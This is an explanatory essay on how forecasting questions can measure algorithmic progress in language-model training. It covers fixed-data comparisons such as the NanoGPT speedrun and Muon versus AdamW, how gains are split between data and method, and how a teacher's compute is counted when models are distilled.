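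The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The copy took 45 minutes to train in May 2024. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, by which time training took 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster. By August the time was down to 1.23 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*.

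None of this came from better text. But the contest measures time, so a contestant can also set a record with faster software that performs just as many operations. Hans Gundlach, who led the study of LSTMs and Transformers described earlier, estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that such improvements contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest. The organisers' early figures fit this estimate. By January 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens read almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

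"The same data" therefore means the same source of text, not the same amount. If a method lets a model learn more from each token, the model reaches the target after fewer tokens, and this rightly counts as an algorithmic gain.

Fixing the tokens as well as the text excludes gains from changing the tokenizer, which most researchers would call part of the method. In January 2025 a contestant finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record, by using a different tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size, which made the model smaller. The organisers list this run as interesting but outside the rules, although the underlying text was the same. A question writer can avoid the problem by fixing only the text and measuring loss per character.

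*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a less obvious case, "document alignment", among the machine-learning improvements. It changes how documents are cut and fed to the model, but not the words in them. It seems right to count this as a gain from the method, since any developer could do it with any text.

A fixed-data test doesn't show that an idea is new, either. METR traced the origins of the ideas behind the records. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed 6.7x of the 31x gain, adapted ideas 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6x. Much of the early progress came from updating a 2019 design with published research. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6x a year. Over the contest's 22 months, the same gain comes to more than 6x a year.

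### What Muon gained

Muon is the best-known invention from the speedrun, and METR rates it as a breakthrough because others adopted it widely. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, used it.

Muon is an optimizer, the part of the training method that decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, calculates an adjustment for each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix (a grid of parameters) at once. Muon keeps a running average of the suggested adjustments, M = UΣV^T, where U and V hold the directions of the adjustment and Σ holds their sizes. It then replaces M with approximately UV^T, which keeps the directions but makes their sizes about equal, so a few large ones don't dominate the adjustment. Calculating UV^T exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW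 still handles some parameters, such as those representing individual tokens.

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35, but the contest's table shows a drop from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. A later paper with the same short title, *Muon* (2025), reports that Muon reached any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, a gain of about 2x that grew slightly with model size.

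Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found the opposite trend. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care and compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss. The advantage of Muon and similar optimizers shrank from 1.4x in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion. Much of the speedup claimed in earlier papers came from poorly tuned baselines. Adjusting only the learning rate in a recipe that many of those papers had copied from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast. Poor tuning can distort a comparison in this way even when both methods train on identical data.

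They also warn against comparing two runs before training ends. Developers lower the learning rate during training, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls. A resolver who measures the gain partway through may misjudge which optimizer is better.

The decline in Muon's advantage may not be permanent. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) held the overall size of each matrix constant during training, and Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to 20–30%. The paper also reports results from a newer track of the speedrun. Prime Intellect explains that this track fixes the model, the data and the architecture, so contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach the target and a tuned version of Muon needed 3,325, a gain of 1.7x.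 The track counts steps but doesn't account for how long each one takes.

That omission can reverse the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models from the same starting parameters on the same data in the same order. Muon ended with the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. When they allowed equal time instead of equal data, AdamW was ahead on both language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. These models had at most 34 million parameters and the code was basic. Wen and colleagues put the overhead below 10% with a proper implementation, so the reversal is probably weak evidence about large training runs. Still, the claim that "Muon beats AdamW on the same data" is incomplete without a statement of what the comparison counts, such as training time.

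The evidence so far suggests that one of the most successful new methods of recent years gives a gain of between 1.1x and 2x over a decent baseline when both use the same data. This is far short of the tenfold jumps that forecasters ask about.

### Fixing the method and changing the data

The reverse experiment measures the gain from better data by keeping the training method fixed and changing the dataset. An early example is DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark whose organisers fixed the training recipe and had contestants compete to build the best dataset. The gain from data is the compute needed with the old data divided by the compute needed with the new data to reach the same performance.

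The leaderboard of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open project for training a small chatbot, tracks the time needed to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests that DataComp-LM introduced. In March 2026, two contributors switched the dataset to Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37x speedup. The two previous records came from changes to model size, number format and batch size, and together gave a 1.10x speedup. This is one step on one small model, but it shows that changing the training data can speed up training more than technical improvements do.

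It also shows how easily gains from data can be credited to algorithms. The Simons Foundation's article on Muon says that training to GPT-2's level once cost $43,000 and that with Muon and a refinement called Polar Express "it now costs just $48". At the leaderboard's price of $24 an hour, the cost before the dataset change was about $66. Muon deserves some credit for the fall from $43,000, but a resolver who relied on the article would not learn that the last $18 came from different training text.

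Gains from better data depend on the test even more than gains from better methods do. Karpathy trained a model on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues. GPT-2 was trained on perhaps 100 billion tokens, so FineWeb-Edu appears to cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of 3 to 4. Gundlach cautions that FineWeb-Edu may be closer to what HellaSwag tests rather than better text in general. In published training curves, the reduction also changes with the length of the run. It is large at first, then becomes a roughly constant head start, then widens again.

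GPT-2 was trained on its small dataset many times over, while the newer runs used each page once. OpenAI could have avoided much of that repetition by collecting more text of the same quality. Gundlach therefore guesses that better text, for a dataset of the same size, accounts for a gain of only 2x to 4x over the period, and that the rest comes from knowing how much text to use and how to use it. That knowledge can contribute as much as the better text, and whether it counts as "data" or "method" depends on how those terms are defined.

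### How much of past progress was data

These small experiments bear on a larger dispute about how much of what forecasters have been calling algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In August 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large part of it is. Ho of Epoch AI, who holds a similar view, considers Millidge's argument the best case for it. Developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay for training data, and Surge AI, one of the companies that supply it, had revenue of over $1 billion.

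Ho also argues that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to explain a tenfold yearly rise in efficiency. V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its recipe should be about a million times more efficient.

This evidence is suggestive, but it mostly shows that data matters and that companies spend heavily on it. It doesn't measure data's share of the gains. Ho isn't fully convinced either, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. An earlier statistical breakdown by Ho and coauthors attributed most of the gains to models needing less data rather than fewer parameters, but the uncertainty was very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

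*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) tries to sort the gains by type. Byrnes calls this a quick attempt by a non-expert, but the categories are useful for anyone writing an exclusion. The last column shows how the categories might explain one case, *nanochat*.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate | Part in *nanochat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Model designs, optimizers, tokenizers | The Transformer itself, then perhaps 10x since 2018 | 5x |
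| Longer context | Ways to fit long documents into memory | Important, but no figure | None given |
| Optimizations for a particular setup | Faster chip code, lower-precision arithmetic | 3x to 20x, with a ceiling | 2.5x |
| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filtering | No general figure | 8x |
| Changes hard to express as efficiency | Human feedback, long reasoning, use of tools | None | None given |

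*nanochat* reached GPT-2's level in January 2026 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy, who summarizes this as a 600-fold reduction over seven years, or about 2.5x a year. Byrnes attributes 6x to cheaper hardware and splits the remaining 100x as shown in the table. Under this split, the strictly algorithmic gain is 5x, or less than 1.3x a year.

The 8x for data looks like the remainder after the other guesses, and a rough check suggests it may be too high. According to *nanochat*'s documentation, the training run took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-2 had about 1.6 billion parameters, so if it was trained on 100 billion tokens, it took almost 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Training compute would then have fallen about 24-fold, while Byrnes's figures for algorithms and data multiply to 40. If algorithms did contribute 5x, data contributed a little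 under 5x. However, the estimate of GPT-2's training compute could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so this doesn't rule out 8x.

Part of the dispute comes from being unclear about how performance is measured. Byrnes points out that better data mainly raises benchmark scores and does much less to reduce a model's loss on a fixed collection of text. Gundlach doubts that better data accounts for most progress in general, but finds the idea more plausible for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Excluding gains from better data is therefore much more important for a forecasting question that uses benchmarks than for one that uses loss.

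### A tenfold gap without synthetic data

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that open data strongly contradicted such small estimates of algorithmic gains. The best example compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023. Each is a family of models trained at several sizes with one recipe. None used distillation, paid data contractors or text chosen to resemble the HellaSwag benchmark. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores as the other two with roughly a tenth of the compute.

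Byrnes answered that Gopher may just have had better text. DeepMind's dataset contained a large news archive and 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, the public dataset behind the other two model families. All of this was ordinary human writing, so a rule that excludes only distillation and synthetic data would allow it. Excluding gains from better data therefore requires a separate rule.

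The commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the gap. Byrnes accepts that DeepMind may have had unpublished techniques or better-tuned settings. The most efficient family is also the oldest, which doesn't fit either side's argument well. The comparison shows that two developers can differ tenfold in efficiency, which is useful when choosing a baseline, but it isn't evidence of progress over time. Training a model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile would show how much of the gap comes from the text.

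The same commenter made the stronger point that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x after the discussion. One of the study's authors replied that it covered progress only up to 2023, which excluded many of the missing ideas, including Muon.

### Why the order of the changes matters

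Even if somebody ran the missing experiments, they might not find a single correct share for data. In another invented example, an old model took 60 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a new one matches it with 5 × 10^24, a twelvefold saving. The developer changed only the method and the data. A researcher then trains the two missing combinations, the old method with the new data and the new method with the old data, to the same level of performance.

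| Compute needed, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | 20 |
| New method | 30 | 5 |

If the developer changed the data first, the new data cut the compute from 60 to 20, a 3x gain, and the new method then cut it from 20 to 5, a 4x gain. If the developer changed the method first, the new method cut the compute from 60 to 30, a 2x gain, and the new data then cut it from 30 to 5, a 6x gain. Both orders use the same four measurements and give a total gain of 12x, but on a logarithmic scale data accounts for 44% of the gain in the first and 72% in the second.

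The two orders give different results because the new data helps the new method twice as much as it helps the old one. That extra factor of 2 comes from combining the data and the method, and no further experiment can assign it to either one. If the last figure in the table were 10 instead of 5, there would be no extra factor, and both orders would give 3x for the data and 2x for the method.

Averaging the two orders with a geometric mean gives about 4.2x for data and 2.8x for the method, which again multiply to 12. Game theorists call the general form of this average the Shapley value. The average splits the credit fairly, but choosing it is still a convention. If a question requires a threefold gain from the method, it resolves yes when the resolver tests on the new data, and no when the resolver tests on the old data or takes the average.

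So "on the same data" isn't precise enough, and the criteria have to name the dataset. For forecasters who want to know how many other developers could repeat a gain, a public dataset that existed when the question opened is the sensible choice, since it shows how much the method helps developers who don't have the originator's data. A test on the developer's own new dataset better shows what the method adds at the frontier, but only the developer can run it, and it could choose whichever dataset makes the method look best.

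Filling in the table also takes a lot of compute. The two missing runs here would together take 50 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as the new model. Researchers would more likely estimate their results from smaller runs, which brings back the uncertainty about gains that change with scale.

### Methods that change the data

Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that an algorithm selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu. Whether a much better filter counts as a better algorithm or better data depends on what the question's criteria hold fixed. If they fix the finished dataset, the gain from the filter doesn't count as algorithmic, because both methods receive the same selected pages. If they fix the raw pool of web pages, filtering is part of the method and the gain counts. Fixing the dataset suits a question about training methods in the narrow sense. Fixing the raw pool makes more sense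 for a question about how quickly a gain could spread, because other developers can copy a published filter as easily as a published optimizer.

Synthetic data is disputed in a similar way. Byrnes counts it as data, while one critic counts it as algorithmic because better algorithms produce better synthetic text. The critic's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games it played against itself. Nobody supplied it with better games, so crediting its success to a dataset would be strange. A workable rule is to hold fixed everything that comes from outside the method and count the data it generates for itself as part of the method, along with the compute used to generate that data. Text written by a stronger model comes from outside, so it falls under the exclusion for distillation.

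Gains from reinforcement learning environments are harder to separate from algorithmic gains. An environment is a practice task with an automatic check, such as a programming problem that comes with tests. Environments and the method for learning from their checks are each of little use without the other. In the extreme case, the table above would show 60 for every combination except the new method with the new data, which would show 5. Whichever change came second would then get credit for the entire twelvefold gain, and the first would get none.

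A fixed-data test on old text would record no gain for such a method, even if it had transformed the field. A test that gives both methods the new environments would count the full 12x as the method's gain. The second result is closer to how most people talk about reasoning models, but it leaves out what developers spend on building the tasks. A question writer could make the comparison more even by training the old method on written solutions to the same tasks. Either way, the writer should say whether environments count as data, because the word "data" alone doesn't make that clear.

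Some methods need less data without improving its quality. *NanoGPT Slowrun* is a contest for such methods. It fixes the data at 100 million tokens from FineWeb, sets no limit on compute, and gives the win to the lowest loss. A question that excludes gains from better data would still count such a method, because the text is the same, but one that excludes gains from added compute might not, because the method may reduce the data it needs by using more compute.

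### More text, less compute

Token superposition training, described in Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, makes the opposite trade. For roughly the first 20–40% of training, the model reads text in bags of several consecutive tokens, averaging the numbers that represent the tokens in each bag. It predicts which tokens the next bag will contain, but not their order. With bags of six, it covers six times as much text for the same number of operations. For the rest of training it reads one token at a time as usual, and the finished model has the same design as an ordinary one.

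In the largest test, on a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, the new method reached a loss of 2.236 after 50,000 steps. Ordinary training took 125,000 steps to reach 2.252. Each step took the same number of FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is at least 2.5x. But the new method used about 2 trillion tokens, while ordinary training used 1.05 trillion.

Tests on a 3-billion-parameter model show what happens when the amounts of text are equal.

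| Training run | Tokens read | Chip-hours | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token superposition | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| Ordinary, stopped at about the same loss | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| Ordinary, stopped at the same amount of text | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |

The new method reaches the same loss with 1.8 times less computing time, but it produces a worse model when trained on the same number of tokens. Nous Research reports both results and notes that the method is counterproductive for a developer who is short of text but has compute to spare.

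This gain should count even under an exclusion for better data, because both methods trained on the same kind of text and one just used more of it. If the criteria require both methods to train on the same number of tokens, the new method won't qualify, and the question will miss a real saving in compute. For a question about training compute, the better rule is to name a pool of text and let developers train each method on as much of it as they choose. The pool must be large enough that the new method doesn't need heavy repetition. A developer with only 1.05 trillion tokens would have to repeat much of its text to use the recipe from the largest test, and Nous Research's results don't show how much of the 2.5x gain would remain.

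## Excluding distilled models that depend on an expensive teacher

Even when two methods train on the same text, one may also have learned from a stronger model. Johnson's bet disqualified every distilled model for this reason. That wording would now disqualify many leading models, because distillation has become a routine part of post-training, often with teachers that add little to the total compute.

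### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the target gives all the probability to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The cat slept on the sofa", the target after "the" is 1 for "sofa" and 0 for everything else. In the original form of distillation, the teacher reads the same passage and its probabilities become the target, perhaps 0.5 for "sofa", 0.3 for "bed" and 0.1 for "floor". The student minimises

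loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A single example now carries information about many tokens, including how plausible the wrong ones are. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, mention this as one of several explanations for why distillation works, and note that researchers haven't agreed on one.

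A student can also learn from text that the teacher generates. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student to predict them like any other text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even when the developer can only query the teacher. DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples (some 4 billion tokens) of output from its reasoning model R1.

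Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that this second method isn't strictly distillation, because the word originally meant training on the teacher's full probabilities. Specialists don't always agree on which method a developer used. Epoch AI describes the R1 students as trained on probabilities, while Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes them as trained on R1's text, which fits the 800,000 written examples better. A question that excludes "distillation" without defining it could therefore still include these student models.

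In the third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades every token of it:

mark = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 4%, the mark is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the mark is +0.7. Extreme marks can destabilise training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA addresses this by comparing the student with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student, so that no mark falls below log(0.8), about −0.22.

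Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer, so a student model learns much faster when its teacher scores every token. Hugging Face reports that this form of distillation gave better results for Qwen3 than reinforcement learning did, while using about a tenth of the chip-hours.

### What the student's own run leaves out

Suppose a baseline model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student matches it with 10^24 FLOP after learning from a teacher that took 10^26. The student's own training run used a tenth of the baseline's compute, but nobody could have trained that student with 10^24 FLOP without the teacher.

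Busbridge and colleagues break the full cost into training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. With the usual rule of thumb, this is approximately

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S and T stand for student and teacher. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it.

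Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. A student with 20 billion parameters that trains on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters supplies probabilities for all those tokens, running it takes 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the student's own training. The total is then almost as much as the baseline's compute, even without counting the teacher's training. But if the student trains mostly on ordinary text and the teacher generates only 4 billion tokens for it, running the teacher takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute used to train the student.

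Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary training. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which grows with the size of the student. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. They think this should be expected, since otherwise training a teacher and then learning from it would beat learning directly from the data.

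This result suggests that distillation can't produce a gain by itself once the teacher's training compute is counted, so any remaining gain must come from something else. The evidence is limited to loss on one collection of English web text, though, and distillation may do better on benchmarks.

### Three rules for the same student

The criteria could exclude distilled models, add the teacher's full training cost to the student's, or add only a share of it. The table applies each rule to the same student and leaves out the cost of running the teacher.

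| Rule | Compute counted | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Count the student alone | 10^24 | 10x |
| Bar all distilled models | The student doesn't qualify | None |
| Add the full teacher | 1.01 × 10^26 | 0.1x |
| Share the teacher among ten students | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.9x |

A bar on distilled models is easy to apply, but it treats all teachers alike, however little compute they used, and, as in Johnson's bet, it discards whatever the student's developers achieved without the teacher. Suppose they retrain the student without its teacher and need 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same performance. Distillation then saved a factor of 4, and everything else saved a factor of 2.5. None of the three rules gives the 2.5x figure. Finding it requires the extra run, which uses less than half the baseline's compute and is therefore one of the less demanding tests a question could require.

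Adding the teacher's full training compute greatly reduces the measured gain if the teacher used far more compute than the student, but barely changes it if the teacher used far less. With a teacher of 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^26, the total is 1.1 × 10^24 and the gain is still 9.1x. The rule measures how much compute a developer starting with nothing would need to produce the student. That may be the wrong measure for a forecaster who worries about dangerous models spreading. If the teacher's weights are public, as R1's are, other developers can train the same student with little more than 10^24 FLOP, and the 0.1x figure that includes the teacher's full compute would be badly misleading.

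European regulators have adopted a similar rule to decide which AI models the law covers. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the compute count for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used in distillation. A small model distilled from a large one therefore still counts as general-purpose AI if the large one did. Regulators can apply this rule without working out why a model was cheap to train.

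Sharing the cost seems fair when a teacher has many uses, but the result depends on how many students there are. With n students, the gain in this case is

10^25 / (10^24 + 10^26 / n)

The gain rises above 1x only with the 12th student, reaches 5x with 100, and never reaches 10x. The first student's gain would be 0.1x on its release and 0.9x once nine more existed, so the answer to a forecasting question could change after its deadline. A developer could also raise the figure by training a few tiny, otherwise unneeded students.

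Dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to use favors the student even more. Suppose the teacher writes 10^15 tokens for customers and 4 billion for the student. The student's share of the teacher's compute is then four millionths, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the gain is back to almost exactly 10x.

For a question about a sudden algorithmic jump, counting all of the teacher's training compute is probably the safest of the three rules, since a developer can't reduce the amount counted by training more students. A yes under this rule would be strong evidence of a real gain, but a no would be weak evidence against one, because the teacher's compute can outweigh the savings from a good method.

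### How researchers treat distilled models

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. They wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run, and thought that compute used elsewhere, such as to train a teacher or generate large amounts of synthetic data, could distort that relationship.

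Excluding distilled models only works if researchers know which models are distilled. The sixfold figure follows the most capable models. Ho and colleagues also tracked the recipes that got the most capability from their compute, and found a faster fall of about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x. Unrecognised distilled models would probably distort this second figure more, because a student's recipe looks very efficient when its teacher's compute isn't counted.

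Hidden distillation could also distort k, which measures how much capability a fixed recipe gains from more compute. If a developer distilled the small models in a family from the largest one, the small models would score higher than their own compute would explain. The family would then appear to gain little from scale, so k would be too low and the estimate of yearly progress too high. Llama 3.1 fits this pattern, with a low k and an estimate of 20x a year, but Ho and colleagues believe that its developers did not distill the smaller models, and they could not explain the result.

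The catch-up figures of 16x to 60x a year from MIRI include distillation, while estimates based on pretraining leave it out.

Epoch AI considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. These companies could invent better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI finds training on the leaders' output the most promising, but tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

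Evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the students needed several times less pretraining compute for a given score on a set of hard science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Because the savings vary so much between tests, they are weak evidence about general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. None of these comparisons includes the teacher's compute.

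As students get smaller, they also lose some abilities much faster than others. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 97.3% on MATH. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and 94.3%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% and 83.9%. The smallest student was therefore about 13 points behind R1 on MATH but 51 points behind on AIME.

Distillation alone is therefore unlikely to take a model past a tenfold threshold on a broad set of tests, but it could easily do so on a single mathematics benchmark. A question that uses a broad index still needs to exclude distilled models, because a fourfold saving from distillation combined with a 2.5-fold saving from everything else would reach the tenfold threshold.

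### Whether the gain keeps growing

Distillation could arguably be counted as algorithmic progress because it is an invented technique, but it is not new. Gwern's *‘knowledge distillation’ directory* lists a 2006 paper on model compression, the 2015 paper that popularised the idea, and work on training on generated sequences from 2016 and self-distillation from 2018. If the gain from distillation is counted in the years when the technique was invented, a developer who uses it in 2026 has not made a new algorithmic gain.

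The alternative view is that distillation keeps producing gains. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given quality about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which reach levels that used to require a bigger model.

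One critic replied that this mistakes a one-time gain for a trend. Small models improve a lot when developers first distil them. After that, each new small model presumably improves on the last by about as much as each new large model does, so distillation adds nothing further unless the method gets better.

Byrnes replied that distilling Claude Opus 4.5 into a model with 50 billion parameters should produce a better student than distilling the older Opus 3.5 into a model of the same size. Equivalently, a 40-billion-parameter student of the newer model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of the older one. The critic accepted this but thought the comparison largely measured better data.

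Both can be right. Suppose, for example, that a student model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP this year. Next year, a student trained with the same compute but a better teacher matches an ordinary model that would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train with this year's methods.

The teacher may have improved because of a new method that also halves the compute needed for ordinary training. An ordinary model can then match the new student with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so distillation still reduces compute by a factor of 4, and the new method accounts for the extra factor of 2. Or the teacher may have improved only because its developer spent more on training it. Distillation then reduces the compute the student's developer needs by a factor of 8, but the extra factor of 2 comes from the teacher's larger budget.

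A student model trained with a given amount of compute can keep improving, as Byrnes says, but the critic is right that this doesn't require any progress in distillation. The critic's view is more useful for a question about algorithms. If a student improves because its teacher uses more compute, counting all of the teacher's compute includes that increase in the total.

A student of fixed size can't improve indefinitely just because its teachers do. Busbridge and colleagues found that a stronger teacher eventually produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Students also sometimes outperform weaker teachers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

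A better way of distilling is an algorithmic gain, and a forecasting question that excludes distilled models would miss it. Keeping the teacher fixed makes such a gain measurable. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of experiment on a model that reads text in images. Its developers trained five teachers with 4 billion parameters each, one for each kind of material, and used them to train a single student with 0.8 billion. They compared two ways of using the teachers' probabilities, one that scores only the token the student generated and another that also compares several likely alternatives. The second gave better results overall, and because the teachers were the same, the improvement came from the method.

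### Teachers that are hard to recognise

Most of what developers do no longer fits the usual form of distillation, in which a small student learns from a large teacher. The table shows how the rules treat less obvious cases. Sharing a teacher's cost changes how much a resolver adds, but not which cases the rule applies to.

| What the model learned from | Bar on distilled models | Adding the teacher's cost |
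|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint of itself | Catches it, unless the rule exempts checkpoints | Adds only the cost of running the checkpoint |
| Specialised versions of the same model | Catches it | Adds each version's extra training |
| A separate teacher no larger than the student | Catches it, unless the rule defines a teacher as larger | Adds the teacher's training, whatever its size |
| Human text that a model selected | Misses it | Adds the cost of running the filter |
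| Text that a model wrote or rewrote | Catches it if "distillation" includes generated text | Adds the writing and the writer's training |
| One score per answer from a model | Misses it, unless the rule names graders | Adds the grader, if the rule names graders |
| Web pages that contain AI output | Catches almost every recent model, if read literally | Requires figures that nobody has |

GLM-5, a large Chinese model, went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, each of which could erode skills from the previous ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage that restores those skills by using checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from the earlier rounds as teachers that grade its answers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

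The compute that produced these checkpoints is already part of GLM-5's total, so a resolver must not add it again. If training a model takes 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it before the last stage, counting the checkpoint from just before that stage as a separate teacher would almost double the total and cut a tenfold gain to about fivefold.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra using more than ten specialised teachers, for tasks such as software engineering, web search and office work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that training on all these tasks together gave each one too little weight in any batch. NVIDIA instead trained separate specialists, had them grade a single student's answers, and then repeated the process with new specialists trained from the improved student. In areas without a specialist, an earlier version of the student served as the teacher.

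These teachers share most of their training with the student, so it makes sense to count the shared pretraining once and then add each specialist teacher's extra training. Pretraining used 20 trillion tokens and 55 billion active parameters (the ones used for any given token), or about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If each teacher's extra training took 1% of that compute, ten teachers would add only 10%. Counting all ten as complete training runs would bring the total to more than 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

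The outside models are harder to account for. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 3.7 million mathematics answers from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 3.5 million programming answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, along with material from several other developers' models. For office tasks, it used answers from what it calls only "a strong model". To add every teacher's full cost, a resolver would need training figures for all of them, including the unnamed one.

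Other models also contributed to the training of some of those teachers. GLM-5 wrote candidate answers for Nemotron's chat training, and GLM-5's developers had used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to choose some of its training problems. The criteria need to specify how far back in this chain a model still counts as a teacher. Counting only direct teachers is arbitrary, but a resolver might be able to apply that rule.

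A teacher's size is a poor guide to how much compute its training took. Hugging Face notes that the specialist teachers in this year's models are usually no larger than the student. Such a teacher can still take far more compute to train if its developer trained it for much longer. By contrast, Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 serves as its own teacher, so no separate teacher has to be trained. Cursor adds a hint to the text the model reads, then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint. A forecasting question that excludes models with compute-intensive teachers should therefore limit the teacher's extra training compute rather than its number of parameters.

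Filtering data with a model passes on much less of that model's knowledge than distillation does. GLM-5's developers had language models score mathematics and science documents, then kept the most educational ones. The student still trains on human writing, so a rule against distillation normally wouldn't exclude any gain from the filter. Giving both methods the same selected documents does exclude it, as with FineWeb-Edu. Choosing practice problems that GPT-5.2 can solve but the student's predecessor usually can't helps the student in a similar way.

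Rewriting is closer to distillation, because the student learns from the other model's wording. The writing usually takes a modest amount of compute. A model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of R1, would use about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 7% of the compute for a 10^24 FLOP student. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European count of training compute includes the generation of synthetic data. A forecasting question could copy that rule, but if it counted only the writing, it would still leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the model that wrote the text.

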